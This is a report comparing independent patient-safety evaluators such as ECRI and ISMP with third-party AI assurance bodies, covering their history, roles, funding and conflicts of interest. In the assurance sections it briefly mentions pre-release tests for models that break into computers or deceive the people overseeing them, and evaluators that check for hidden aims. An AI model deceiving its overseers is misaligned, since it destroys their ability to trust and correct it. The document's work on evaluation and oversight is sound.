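# Independent patient-safety evaluators as a template for third-party AI assurance

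## What patient-safety evaluators and AI assurance bodies do

ECRI is a nonprofit in Plymouth Meeting, Pennsylvania, that tests medical devices, investigates accidents involving them and warns hospitals about the dangers it finds. It does not make or sell the devices it evaluates, and it has no legal power over the companies that do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ECRI, with an office in Plymouth Meeting, is tops in medical technology* (2015) compared it with Consumer Reports, the American magazine that tests consumer products for its subscribers.

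An evaluator is an organization that tests or investigates other companies' products in this way, and a vendor is a company whose product it judges. In the past few years, evaluators have also appeared for artificial intelligence. Their work is called third-party AI assurance, which means that a body other than the developer or deployer (the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital) checks an AI system or claims about it. ECRI and similar patient-safety organizations have done comparable work for more than fifty years, with some clear successes and some long-standing gaps, and could serve as a template for AI assurance.

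### Why hospitals wanted an outside judge

Until 1976, no federal body in the United States had to approve a medical device before it went on sale. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under a 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only against devices already on the market, and only if they were adulterated (made in unsanitary conditions, for example) or falsely labelled. The FDA had to file separate cases in different states and argue in court that the device counted as a drug, and judges often disagreed.

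In 1970 a government panel, the Cooper Committee, searched ten years of medical literature for harm from devices and found about 10,000 injuries, 751 of them fatal. MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs* attributes 512 of the deaths to heart valves, 89 to pacemakers and 10 to intrauterine contraceptives, which also caused 8,000 of the injuries. A literature search finds only published accidents, so the real totals were probably higher. Ordinary ward equipment could account for at most the remaining 140 deaths, perhaps because when a resuscitator fails, the death is easily attributed to the condition that made resuscitation necessary.

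Hospital staff could not fill the gap themselves. One equipment manager, writing in the trade magazine TechNation, recalled setting up a department at a large New England hospital in the early 1970s. Despite ten years with device makers and distributors, the manager did not know enough to advise the doctors, nurses and administrators who asked for help. ECRI membership solved the problem by providing every back issue of its journal on microfiche and access to an engineer by telephone. A single hospital could not sensibly test every brand of a product in order to buy one, but many hospitals could jointly pay someone to test them all once.

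### How ECRI and ISMP began

Joel Nobel, ECRI's founder, was a young surgeon in Philadelphia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Joel J. Nobel, 79, patient-safety advocate* (2014), a four-year-old patient died at Presbyterian Hospital in 1968 because a defibrillator malfunctioned. Nobel had told administrators several times that week that the machine was not working. The hospital already had information that might have saved the child but did not act on it, a problem that better testing alone does not fix.

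The date of the child's death is doubtful. The death notice from ECRI (2014) says Nobel interned at Presbyterian before his surgical residency at a different hospital, and that he conceived of the institute in the early 1960s. The 2015 newspaper profile dates his best-known invention, a mobile resuscitation cart called MAX, to three years before the founding, while ECRI's website says the child's death prompted the cart. These accounts are easier to reconcile if the child died around 1964, soon after Nobel qualified. Nobody disputes that he founded the Emergency Care Research Institute, later shortened to ECRI, in 1968.

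ECRI's first evaluation covered manual resuscitators, the hand-squeezed bags that push air into the lungs of a patient who has stopped breathing. Nobel's group tested 18 brands, rated nine "unacceptable" and told hospitals not to buy them. Erin Sparnon, an ECRI engineering manager, writes in *ECRI Perspectives* (ACCE News, 2021) that some bags delivered too little air for most adults, some were hard to assemble correctly, and one, as she remembered it, could be put together so that it sucked air out of the patient. By her count, manufacturers withdrew eight and improved several others; according to the obituary, all nine left the market. Nobel could find no one to publish the results, so he started a journal, *Health Devices*, and printed them there in April 1971.

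ECRI compared the products and told buyers which ones were bad, and the manufacturers responded to the threat of lost sales. No regulator took part. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's current chief executive, calls this a "market-pressure approach" in *Awareness Alone Won't Improve Medical Device Safety*.

The resuscitator results were typical of ECRI's early tests. Elliot Sloane, who joined ECRI in 1975, wrote in ACCE's *Our Tribute to Dr. Joel Nobel* (2014) that half or more of the devices tested in those years were mediocre at best, and many were a threat to life or limb. By 2014, he said, most tests found good or excellent products that differed in features and price. Sloane was mourning a friend, and his comparison cannot separate ECRI's influence from that of the 1976 federal device law. Still, it suggests that evaluators find the most problems in fields nobody has examined before.

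Laboratory tests find the faults that engineers think to look for. ECRI set up its Problem Reporting Network to catch the rest. Hospital staff could use this free, confidential channel to report equipment that had failed them. ECRI now dates the network to 1972, but its own timeline gives 1971, as does the ECRI engineer Albert de Richemond in Olympio and Morell's *The Role of ECRI in Medical Device Incidents* (2007).

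Medication errors required a different kind of organization, because the drug itself may be fine. In 1974 two pharmacists at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, Michael Cohen and Neil Davis, heard that a patient at a local hospital had died of an insulin overdose. According to Rosenthal (2022), in *One Error, One Journal Article, One Movement Toward Medication Safety*, Davis edited the journal *Hospital Pharmacy* and suggested that Cohen write up the case. The article grew into a regular column, whose first instalment, in March 1975, was about a handwritten "4 U" of insulin (four units) that somebody had read as 40.

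Cohen's column had a rule of reporting what had happened but never who had done it. In *Prescription for Safety in Health Care*, Cohen (2002) recalled wondering why anyone would risk sending in such stories, but never running short of them. Managers were less keen, and one hospital administrator complained to the head of Cohen's hospital that the column would embarrass staff and frighten patients away. A nursing magazine ran a similar column by Cohen on condition that it include no cases in which a patient died.

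Cohen's work became the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), registered as a nonprofit in 1994. ISMP typically finds that the product itself made a mistake more likely, through a confusing label, a name too close to another drug's or a badly designed package. In 1992 Cohen and Davis went on national television with reports of 70 deaths from lidocaine, a heart drug and anaesthetic, in a syringe whose design allowed massive overdoses. The syringe soon left the market. In 2020 ISMP became a wholly owned subsidiary of the larger ECRI (ECRI, *Two Patient Safety Leaders Announce Formal Affiliation*).

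### Who does what in patient safety

ECRI and ISMP work among several other bodies with different jobs and different powers.

| Body | What it examines | For whom | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (regulator) | Devices, before and after they go on sale | The public | Yes: it can refuse entry to the market, order recalls and stop sales |
| ECRI (evaluator) | Devices and other technology that hospitals use, often brand against brand | Mainly member hospitals | No |
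| ISMP (medication-error body) | Medication errors and the labels, names and packages behind them | Pharmacists, nurses and doctors | No |
| Leapfrog Group (public grader) | The safety records of hospitals | Employers who buy health cover, and patients | No |
| Joint Commission (accreditor) | Whether hospitals meet set standards, by periodic inspection | Hospitals, and the payers who rely on accreditation | Not by law, but it can withhold accreditation |
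| Patient Safety Organization, or PSO | Safety events that health providers report in confidence | The providers that report | No |

The FDA's powers over medical devices date largely from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Nobel testified at the Senate hearings on the law in 1973. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) describes how the law divided devices into three classes by risk, provided for review before sale, and gave the FDA authority to act on problems afterwards. The legal test is a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. That determines whether a company may sell an infusion pump, but a hospital choosing among 25 legally sold pumps wants to know which is best. This is probably why ECRI survived after the FDA gained these powers.

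A 2008 case shows how the roles of an independent evaluator and a regulator differ. An 11-hour-old baby in Minneapolis was burned when his bassinet caught fire. Mark Bruley, ECRI's head of accident investigation, suspected the heater above it, then found that the heater had been recalled in 1994 but had stayed on the market. The FDA had the power to act, and its database already held five reports of scorched mattresses under the same equipment, but it took an outside investigator to connect the evidence. ECRI proposed a worldwide recall and urged owners to destroy the heaters. When Bruley saw them for sale on eBay, he could only write to the company and ask it to remove the listings. The listings stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

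Bodies without legal force sometimes rely on bodies that have more to get their recommendations followed, because a hospital finds a recommendation harder to ignore when an inspector may ask about it. The Joint Commission told hospitals that from 2003 they would have to address six named safety issues each year. In 2021, ACCE News reported, the Commission referred hospitals to ISMP's guidelines in an alert on infusion pumps.

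The Leapfrog Group began as a coalition of large employers and now publishes free letter grades for hospitals. In November it graded most general hospitals from A to F (Leapfrog Group, 2026). Much of its information comes from a voluntary hospital survey, and this has become a weakness. After a court ordered the removal of hospitals that declined to take part, the number with a D fell from 224 in autumn 2025 to 55 the following spring, and the number with an F fell from 22 to five, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores*. Some hospitals may have improved, but a change that large in half a year mostly reflects the removals.

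Patient safety organizations (PSOs) exist because hospitals fear that a frank report will end up in a lawsuit. A 2005 federal law created them. *Patient Safety Organizations Program*, from AHRQ, the federal agency in charge, explains that providers report voluntarily and the law keeps their reports privileged and confidential. In 2025, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that the program had helped some hospitals but had fallen short as a source of national learning. Some hospitals still doubted the legal protection and withheld data, and definitions of harm varied too widely to combine the reports easily.

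Each row of the table describes a role, and one organization can fill several. ECRI, for example, has been a PSO since 2008, and the PSO it now runs with ISMP has gathered data on more than 8 million safety events, by ECRI's count. ECRI also sold purchasing advice to hospitals until it spun off that business as Staritas, in which it keeps a stake.

### What third-party AI assurance covers

In AI, "assurance" covers at least three jobs. One is testing a model before release. An outside evaluator gets early access and gives the model tasks meant to reveal dangerous abilities or conduct, such as breaking into computers or deceiving the people in charge of it. The results describe one version of the model under test conditions, and they give little idea of how a hospital chatbot that another company builds on that model will behave.

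An auditor of a company's safety practices assesses the developer as an organization. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as a thorough outside check of whether what a leading developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. The audit requires deep access to non-public information. It covers released products, models the company uses only internally, information security, and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It recommends the first as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also lists what is still missing, including enough competent auditors and stronger incentives for companies to submit to audits.

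Evaluating a system in use means examining the finished tool where people work with it, such as an AI scribe that drafts doctors' notes in a real clinic with its own patients and habits. ECRI already does some of this. It has assessed AI tools for imaging, anaesthesia, colonoscopy and fall prevention, and in 2026 it opened its reporting network to suspected AI errors. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and the answers are impressions, so the survey is weak evidence of how often AI tools fail. But about a third of respondents could not tell whether they had seen a failure, much like the New England equipment manager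 fifty years earlier.

The law leaves gaps that independent evaluators could fill. Thomason and colleagues point out that many hospital AI tools, such as those for triage or for allocating beds and staff, may not count as medical devices, and that small and rural hospitals often lack the people and data to check them. They compare this to the situation with medical devices before 1976 and call for a single federal framework for health AI. Experience with devices suggests that hospitals would still need independent comparisons of AI tools under such a framework.

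Several organizations already work on AI assurance. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and assesses the resulting risks. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden aims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release, but relies on developers for access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, promotes outside audits of leading AI companies and works on how to conduct them. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology vendors, writes guidance on the responsible use of AI in medicine.

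Few of these jobs closely match ECRI's. Testing before release happens at the same stage as the FDA's review of a device, but the tester usually cannot stop the sale. A company audit is more like the Joint Commission's inspection of a hospital, except that the auditor inspects the technology's maker rather than its users. Only evaluation in use resembles Nobel's work on the resuscitators, and most of the best-known AI evaluators concentrate on other work. Anyone who calls for "an ECRI for AI" needs to specify which of these jobs they mean.

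Anyone proposing ECRI as a template for AI assurance also has to say which part of it they mean. ECRI has a funding source, conflict-of-interest rules, a way of getting hold of products, test methods, a way of publishing the results, a reporting channel, a procedure for ranking new hazards, and some means of getting hospitals to act. Some of these parts may transfer to AI while others don't, and the answer may differ between an AI tool in a hospital and a general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people use. A reporting channel, for instance, needs only users who notice faults and are willing to describe them, and ECRI has already extended its own to cover AI. Access is harder to transfer, because anyone with a resuscitator can test it without asking the manufacturer, whereas an auditor who wants to see how an AI company decides that a model is safe needs the company's permission.

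## Who pays for patient-safety evaluation

ECRI earns its money by selling information and advice, mostly to hospitals. In 2024 it took in $80.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Emergency Care Research Institute*, a compilation of its tax filings. About 97% came from program services, the tax form's term for what a nonprofit sells in the course of its mission, and none came from donations. ECRI lost $2.8 million that year, its fifth annual loss in six years.

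### ECRI's accounts

| Year | Total revenue ($ million) | From program services | Expenses | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 | +3.0 |
| 2019 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 69.7 | −1.3 |
| 2020 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.6 | −3.8 |
| 2021 | 84.9 | 71.5 | 70.7 | +14.2 |
| 2022 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 79.3 | −4.1 |
| 2023 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 80.7 | −3.1 |
| 2024 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 83.2 | −2.8 |

From 2014 to 2024, ECRI's revenue from program services covered its expenses only in 2021. That revenue rose every year, but expenses rose faster. Investment income, small gifts and gains on asset sales made up the difference until 2018 and have usually fallen short since. The five annual losses total $15.0 million, slightly more than the 2021 surplus. ECRI is in no immediate danger because it had net assets of $41.6 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover about six months' expenses.

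Staff account for most of the cost. Siviq's *Emergency Care Research Institute*, which breaks down the 2024 filing, puts pay and benefits at $64.7 million, or 78% of expenses, for an organization with 532 employees. An evaluator needs its engineers, doctors and pharmacists all year, however many subscriptions it sells, so it cannot cut costs quickly when sales fall.

The 2021 surplus was mostly a one-off. It included $3.5 million of gains on assets and $9.0 million of contributions, whereas ECRI received less than $3 million in contributions in every other year from 2014 to 2024. The filing data do not include the giver's name, but it was probably the US government. In April 2020 ECRI got approval for a Paycheck Protection Program loan of between $5 million and $10 million to protect 462 jobs, according to ppp.directory. This federal program backed loans to small employers during the pandemic.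 Borrowers who spent at least 60% of the money on payroll could have the loan forgiven, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *PPP Loan Forgiveness*. Nonprofits generally report a forgiven PPP loan as a contribution.

ECRI's liabilities also rose by $9.0 million in 2020, about what such a loan would have added. Some of that increase may instead be debt ECRI took on when it took over ISMP that year. Still, a forgiven loan is a much more likely explanation than an anonymous $9 million gift. If that explanation is right, ECRI, which is funded almost entirely by sales, owed its only good year since 2018 largely to taxpayers.

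ECRI's underlying loss in 2024 was about as large as the one it reported, because two unusual items roughly canceled out. It sold property and other assets for $14.0 million, which was $2.7 million less than their book value. Without that it would nearly have broken even, but it also had $2.7 million of miscellaneous revenue, up from $0.2 million the year before. The assets sold apparently included its old headquarters in Plymouth Meeting (it is now based in nearby Willow Grove), because a $9.2 million mortgage disappeared from the accounts and the value of its land, buildings and equipment fell from $18.2 million to $1.6 million.

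### Subscriptions paid in advance

Members pay ECRI in advance. At the end of 2024, it held $32.3 million for work it had not yet delivered, or about five months of program revenue. This deferred revenue counts as a liability because ECRI owes members either the service or a refund. It becomes income month by month as ECRI delivers the service.

Members pay for their subscriptions in advance, so ECRI can begin a long test without first finding a buyer for the result. Advance payment also makes ECRI's income less dependent on any one rating. By the time a manufacturer complains about a poor rating, members have already paid, and their subscriptions cover much more than that one report.

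Because members pay in advance, ECRI would keep reporting income for months after they stopped renewing, even as its cash receipts declined. Its deferred revenue fell by $1.1 million during 2024, although revenue rose by $2.8 million. The drop could reflect weaker renewals or a change in billing dates.

ECRI's income from members is also less evenly spread than the word "membership" suggests. To keep its status as a public charity, ECRI has to report how much it receives from payers who each provide more than 1% of its support in a year (roughly $600,000), counting only the part above 1%. In its 2020 filing, reproduced by ProPublica, that total was between $14.4 million and $16.7 million a year from 2016 to 2019, about a quarter of ECRI's receipts. The filing doesn't identify the payers, but they are too big to be ordinary community hospitals and are more likely government agencies, large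 hospital systems or purchasing groups. Losing one of them would noticeably reduce ECRI's income.

The same filing divides ECRI's sales into two lines. Memberships and publications brought in $51.1 million in 2020 and cost $37.6 million to produce. Technical assistance, which includes accident investigations and work for federal and state agencies, brought in $16.0 million and cost $12.7 million. Together, the two lines made $16.8 million before overheads, which did not cover the $23.2 million of management and fundraising costs.

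### Many buyers against one vendor

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who pays. Suppose that comparing eight infusion pumps costs $300,000, nearly all of it fixed, because the engineers do the same work however many hospitals read the report. Suppose also that reading the report gives each hospital a 1% chance of avoiding a $50,000 mistake, which makes it worth an average of $500 per hospital. No hospital would commission the test alone, but if 3,000 hospitals share the cost, each pays only $100.

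Now suppose that one of the eight manufacturers offers to pay the $300,000 instead.

| Illustrative example | 3,000 hospitals pay | One vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each payer | $100 | $300,000 |
| Income lost if one unhappy payer leaves | 0.03% | 100% |
| Effect of a harsh but correct verdict on the payer | Helps it avoid a bad purchase | Costs it sales |

An evaluator could be honest whoever pays it. But if the vendor pays, the evaluator has to act against its own interest to be honest, and must do so every time the contract comes up for renewal. Splitting the fee among all eight manufacturers would give each less influence over the evaluator, but would not fully solve the problem, because they would all prefer a test that nobody fails.

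Funding from buyers protects an evaluator from pressure by the companies it judges, but exposes it to pressure from the buyers. Hospitals would rather hear that an accident was caused by a faulty pump than by their staff. They also want reports on the products they are about to buy, which may not be the ones that harm the most patients. ECRI's sales staff have a financial reason to please hospitals. In 2020, ECRI tied part of two sales executives' pay to revenue, and one of them, whose base salary was $114,000, received about $180,000 on top of it, apparently mostly in commission. ECRI has also earned money from manufacturers by selling them market data.

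Patients, who have the most at stake, pay for none of this directly and have no say in what ECRI tests.

### Price data and the Staritas spin-out

ECRI has always sold other products alongside its safety work. For about fifty years it sold hospitals price benchmarks, which show a buyer what others paid for the same equipment, and more recently it sold a service for managing product recalls. An organization with such a mix can use cross-subsidy, in which the profit on one product pays for another that would lose money alone.

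Price data are much easier to sell than safety evaluations. A purchasing manager who saves $200,000 on a scanner can show the saving in the budget, but a hospital has no record of a patient burn that was prevented. An organization that wants to test dangerous equipment therefore has good reason to sell price comparisons as well.

ECRI's tax filings combine all types of membership in a single line, so how much its price data contributed is unknown. The losses since 2019 occurred while ECRI still owned the price-data business. Either that business's profits were too small to cover the rest of ECRI's work, or the losses would have been even larger without them.

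In April 2026 ECRI turned both services into a separate company, Staritas, with money from Accel-KKR, a private-equity firm that invests in software companies. ECRI said that nearly 90% of the top US hospitals and health systems used the services, and that the services helped customers identify up to $13 billion a year in "opportunity savings". This is the amount hospitals could save if they acted on the data, and what they actually save may be much lower.

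The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the deal. ECRI keeps a stake in Staritas but did not disclose how much Accel-KKR invested or how much ECRI would receive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ECRI, a Philly-area healthcare safety nonprofit, is spinning out a supply chain*. A spokesperson did not tell the newspaper how many employees had moved or how much of the 2024 revenue came from the unit. ECRI signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025, so if it follows the same timetable, the first accounts to show the split will appear in late 2027.

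Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, argued for the move in a letter to members and partners, writing that the business was valuable but "wasn't directly tied to our core mission" of reducing preventable harm. ECRI can now put its money and attention into safety, including a renovated device-testing laboratory due to be in full use in summer 2026.

Selling part of its price-benchmarking business while it was worth a lot may also have been better for ECRI commercially than watching it decline. Price benchmarking has become a software business with well-funded competitors. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI spins out healthcare supply chain division into Staritas* reports that in November an investment firm completed a $2.6 billion purchase of Premier, which sells similar data. ECRI had about $47 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2024 and could hardly have kept up.

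The first argument against the deal is that ECRI could not break even with its most saleable product and now has to cover its overheads without it. ECRI spent $21.9 million on management and general costs in 2024, and if those costs do not shrink with the organization, fewer sales will have to cover them. The money from Accel-KKR may make up the difference for some years, but it is a one-time payment for an asset that ECRI no longer fully owns, whereas subscriptions bring in recurring revenue.

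It is also odd to give up recall management in the name of safety, because hospitals use the service to find out which of their devices are under recall and to make sure that someone deals with them. Missed recalls are the kind of problem ECRI exists to prevent. The heater that burned the baby in Minneapolis had been under recall for 14 years. Under private-equity ownership, the service may get better software, but its owners will expect a return, usually by selling the company within several years, and they could raise prices or drop unprofitable customers. ECRI has not disclosed whether its stake gives it any say in such decisions, or whether its investigators still get data from the recall service.

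The deal looks reasonable if the price was good and ECRI's overheads fall, but neither figure is public. For anyone who wants to copy ECRI, it matters more that the organization built its reputation while running a price-data business and has not yet operated for long without one.

ISMP is a smaller example of the same dependence. It had $3.2 million in net assets when ECRI took it over. Its own pandemic loan was for between $350,000 and $1 million and covered 24 jobs. Before the takeover, its income came from newsletter subscriptions, teaching, consulting, grants and donations. It also owned Med-ERRS, a company that drug makers paid to check proposed names and labels for possible confusion, so some of its income came from vendors. ECRI's 2024 accounts include a $1.7 million loss on its investment in ISMP, which suggests that ISMP does not cover its costs and that ECRI makes up the difference.

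### Other ways to pay

The Joint Commission charges the hospitals it inspects an annual fee and a separate fee for the inspection, and larger hospitals pay more. This is close to vendor funding, because the hospital being judged pays the evaluator and can switch to a rival accreditor if it finds the Commission too strict. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, provides an outside check. It accepts accreditation from approved bodies as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions, and the government can withdraw that approval. An accreditor that passed everyone would therefore risk losing its main selling point, and without some check of this kind its certificates would be worth little.

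Leapfrog was first funded by large employers, who pay for their workers' hospital treatment and so have a strong reason to want bad hospitals exposed. In principle, their dues make Leapfrog independent of the hospitals it grades. But Leapfrog also sells licences to its data and charges hospitals that want to use their grades in advertising. Only hospitals with good grades have reason to advertise them, so this income gives Leapfrog a small interest in grading generously. Employers could also lose interest and stop paying, as people who fund campaigns often do.

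A 2002 state law created the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which collects reports of accidents and near misses (errors that staff catch before they do harm) from the state's hospitals and surgical centres. The state funds the Authority through a compulsory surcharge on those facilities' licences, so no hospital can stop paying because it dislikes a finding or benefit while others bear the cost. The Authority hired ECRI, with ISMP as a partner, to set up and run its reporting system, so for years the surcharge also helped support these two voluntary organizations.

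A levy probably protects an evaluator from the people it studies better than the other arrangements do, but it requires legislation, which a later legislature can repeal. The Pennsylvania law also capped the total that the state could collect at $5 million in the first year, with later increases for inflation, so the Authority's income does not rise with the number of reports it has to read.

Federal contracts can pay for work that no hospital would buy. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has designated ECRI as one of its Evidence-based Practice Centers, which review the research on treatments and publish their conclusions publicly. For about twenty years ECRI also ran AHRQ's National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free public collection of medical guidelines. In July 2018 the federal funding ended and the site closed, within weeks of the notice and regardless of how many doctors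 used it. ECRI set up a replacement.

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy, and layoffs began days later. AHRQ's staff and grant-making collapsed over 2025 and 2026. The new administration made these cuts because it wanted a smaller department. They did not depend on any evaluator publishing unwelcome findings, and better work would not have prevented them.

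The damage to AHRQ also affects Patient Safety Organizations, even though they get no federal funding for their work. They depend on AHRQ to keep the official list of such organizations, because a hospital's reports have legal protection only if the organization that receives them is on that list.

ECRI seems to have limited exposure to federal funding cuts. Its 2024 filing indicates that it did not need the special audit required of nonprofits that spend $750,000 or more in federal grants in a year. Its government contracts are harder to identify because they are reported among program services. Technical assistance, which probably includes most of them, made up 24% of program revenue in 2020. ECRI also sells some memberships to government buyers, and in 2023 it had a senior salesperson for government accounts. Losing all federal work would hurt ECRI, but it could survive, unlike a research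 group that depended on AHRQ grants.

| Who pays | Example | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of the product | ECRI | Many payers want the truth about the product | Non-members cannot read the results |
| Those under inspection | Joint Commission | Medicare's approval depends on credible inspections | Strictness can drive away customers |
| Employers | Leapfrog | Funders do not run the hospitals | Dues are voluntary |
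| Facilities, through a levy | Pennsylvania authority | Nobody can opt out | Depends on a law and its cap |
| Federal government | AHRQ contracts and grants | Can pay for work that is free to all | One political decision can end it |

### The paywall

Buyer funding works only if people who do not pay cannot get the product. In the example of the infusion pumps, 3,000 hospitals each paid $100 for a report worth $500 to them. If the evaluator published it for everyone, any hospital could cancel, keep the $100 and still read the report. If 2,000 did so, the remaining 1,000 would have to pay $300 each, and some of them would leave too. Once fewer than 600 were left, the price would pass $500 and no hospital would have a reason to stay. No one would then get a report, although it was worth $1.5 million to the hospitals and cost $300,000 to make.

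So ECRI reserves its detailed product comparisons for members. This is sensible, but it wastes much of the value of the work, because serving another reader costs almost nothing once the report exists. If another 3,000 hospitals would benefit from the pump comparison but do not subscribe, the paywall forgoes another $1.5 million of value to protect $300,000 of income. The hospitals left out are likely to be small and poor, and these also have the fewest engineers.

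Those figures are invented, but the paywall does exclude real people. A patient going home with a pump cannot look up its rating. A researcher who suspects that ECRI's test was wrong has to buy the report to check it, and most will not bother. This is bad for ECRI too, because testers find their own mistakes through criticism. Manufacturers fear bad press as well as lost sales, so a warning also has less force when the public can't see it.

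The other funding models avoid this for different reasons. The Pennsylvania authority can give its safety advice away because the facilities have to pay regardless. Leapfrog's employers want the grades published because unseen grades put no pressure on hospitals. Vendors will also pay for free distribution when the verdict is good, which gives the public open access to the information it has least reason to trust.

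ECRI has a paywall, but it publishes free yearly lists of the ten worst technology hazards and the ten most pressing patient-safety concerns, along with other free papers, and it accepts problem reports from anyone. Its risk-reduction programmes also reach federally funded health centres and free clinics that, by its count, serve 32 million Americans a year. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration has paid for much of that work, which removes the paywall for poor clinics but makes their access depend on federal funding.

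ECRI generally gives away its warnings about dangerous devices and charges for its product comparisons. This is defensible, because a hospital that hasn't paid should still hear that a device may kill someone. But a general warning is much less informative than a test result. Non-members can read which kinds of technology worry ECRI this year, but not which brand of pump did worst in its laboratory.

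## Who pays for AI evaluation

The best-known AI evaluators get their money from donors, governments or the developers whose models they test, and none relies on subscriptions from the people who buy AI. Several also use the models they test free of charge.

### Donors

METR runs on donations, and the supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also given it money, and it has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models.

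The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

AVERI, which promotes outside audits, takes gifts from people who work or have worked at frontier AI developers. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, lists its donors in *The Launch of AVERI*. They include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the insurer AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the money, and no frontier developer is on the list. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage defends the employees' gifts as coming from people who "know where the bodies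 are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but most of these people were also paid partly in shares, so their gifts come from wealth that grows when the company does well.

By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn. That is about $460,000 per employee per year, compared with the roughly $156,000 per employee that ECRI spent in 2024. AVERI's budget has to cover more than salaries, but much of the difference probably comes from the job market. AI companies want to hire the same people as AVERI, while hospital engineers who join ECRI do not usually turn down much higher pay from a pump manufacturer. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting was limited partly by its fundraising, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

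Donations have one clear advantage over subscriptions. METR can publish its work for everyone, because its donors lose nothing when strangers read it.

But donor funding can be as concentrated as any other source of income. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI, and if it changed its priorities, several organizations would have to look for money at the same time. It is also not fully independent of the AI industry, because Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies much of its money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

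A donor's reputation also affects the evaluator's. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long worried about AI catastrophes. A donor who cares about a risk has no obvious reason to want it exaggerated. Still, an evaluator whose funders all expect disaster will struggle to persuade a sceptical government that it would have reported good news just as readily.

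### What free model access is worth

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies charge for when people use their models, so free tokens amount to free use. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits.

METR has not said how much this gift is worth, but a rough calculation with invented numbers gives some idea. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 long tasks and ten attempts at each, and each attempt would cost $40 at the normal price. Testing one model would then cost $80,000, and testing ten models a year would cost $800,000. That is similar in size to the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for computing in July 2026. At AVERI's budget per employee, that grant would pay for little more than one person for a year.

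On these figures, a well-funded evaluator could afford to pay for its own use of released models, and donors who care about independence could cover the bill fairly cheaply. METR's bill may be much larger, though, because METR uses tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several labs gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Such access is close to cash, since METR would otherwise have to fund that work itself.

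Barnes rightly listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives, because a developer can withdraw that access without breaking a contract or giving a reason. Access to a model before its release has no list price, so donors cannot replace it with funding.

A rule could require developers to give evaluators the access they now give as a favour. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Kahn. An evaluator that gets access under such a rule is much less indebted to the developer.

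### Developers and governments

Apollo Research started on grants and also charges developers for evaluations. Commercial audit firms, such as Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor that now sells AI assurance, get all their revenue from such fees. ECRI avoided this kind of vendor funding.

Having developers pay for their own evaluations has advantages. They have plenty of money, and an auditor under contract can demand documents and staff time that a charity can only request. Financial auditing has worked this way for a century, but the arrangement also produced the Enron scandal of 2001, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of an energy company that was also paying it millions in consulting fees.

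Governments pay for a few evaluators directly. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute. Congress allowed its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million in 2024, less than half of what Epoch AI got from one donor in October 2026. Neither government body needs developers' money, but both need their cooperation to see models early. Both governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and Britain has signed partnership agreements with several of the companies whose models its institute tests.

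| Evaluator | Main source of money | Cash from developers | Other help from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | None | Free use of models |
| AVERI | Donations | None from companies, some from employees | Offers of free use |
| Apollo Research | Grants and fees | Yes | Early access to models |
| Schellman and other audit firms | Clients' fees | Yes | Access under contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes | None | Early access to models |
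| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxes | None | Early access to models |

### The White House accord

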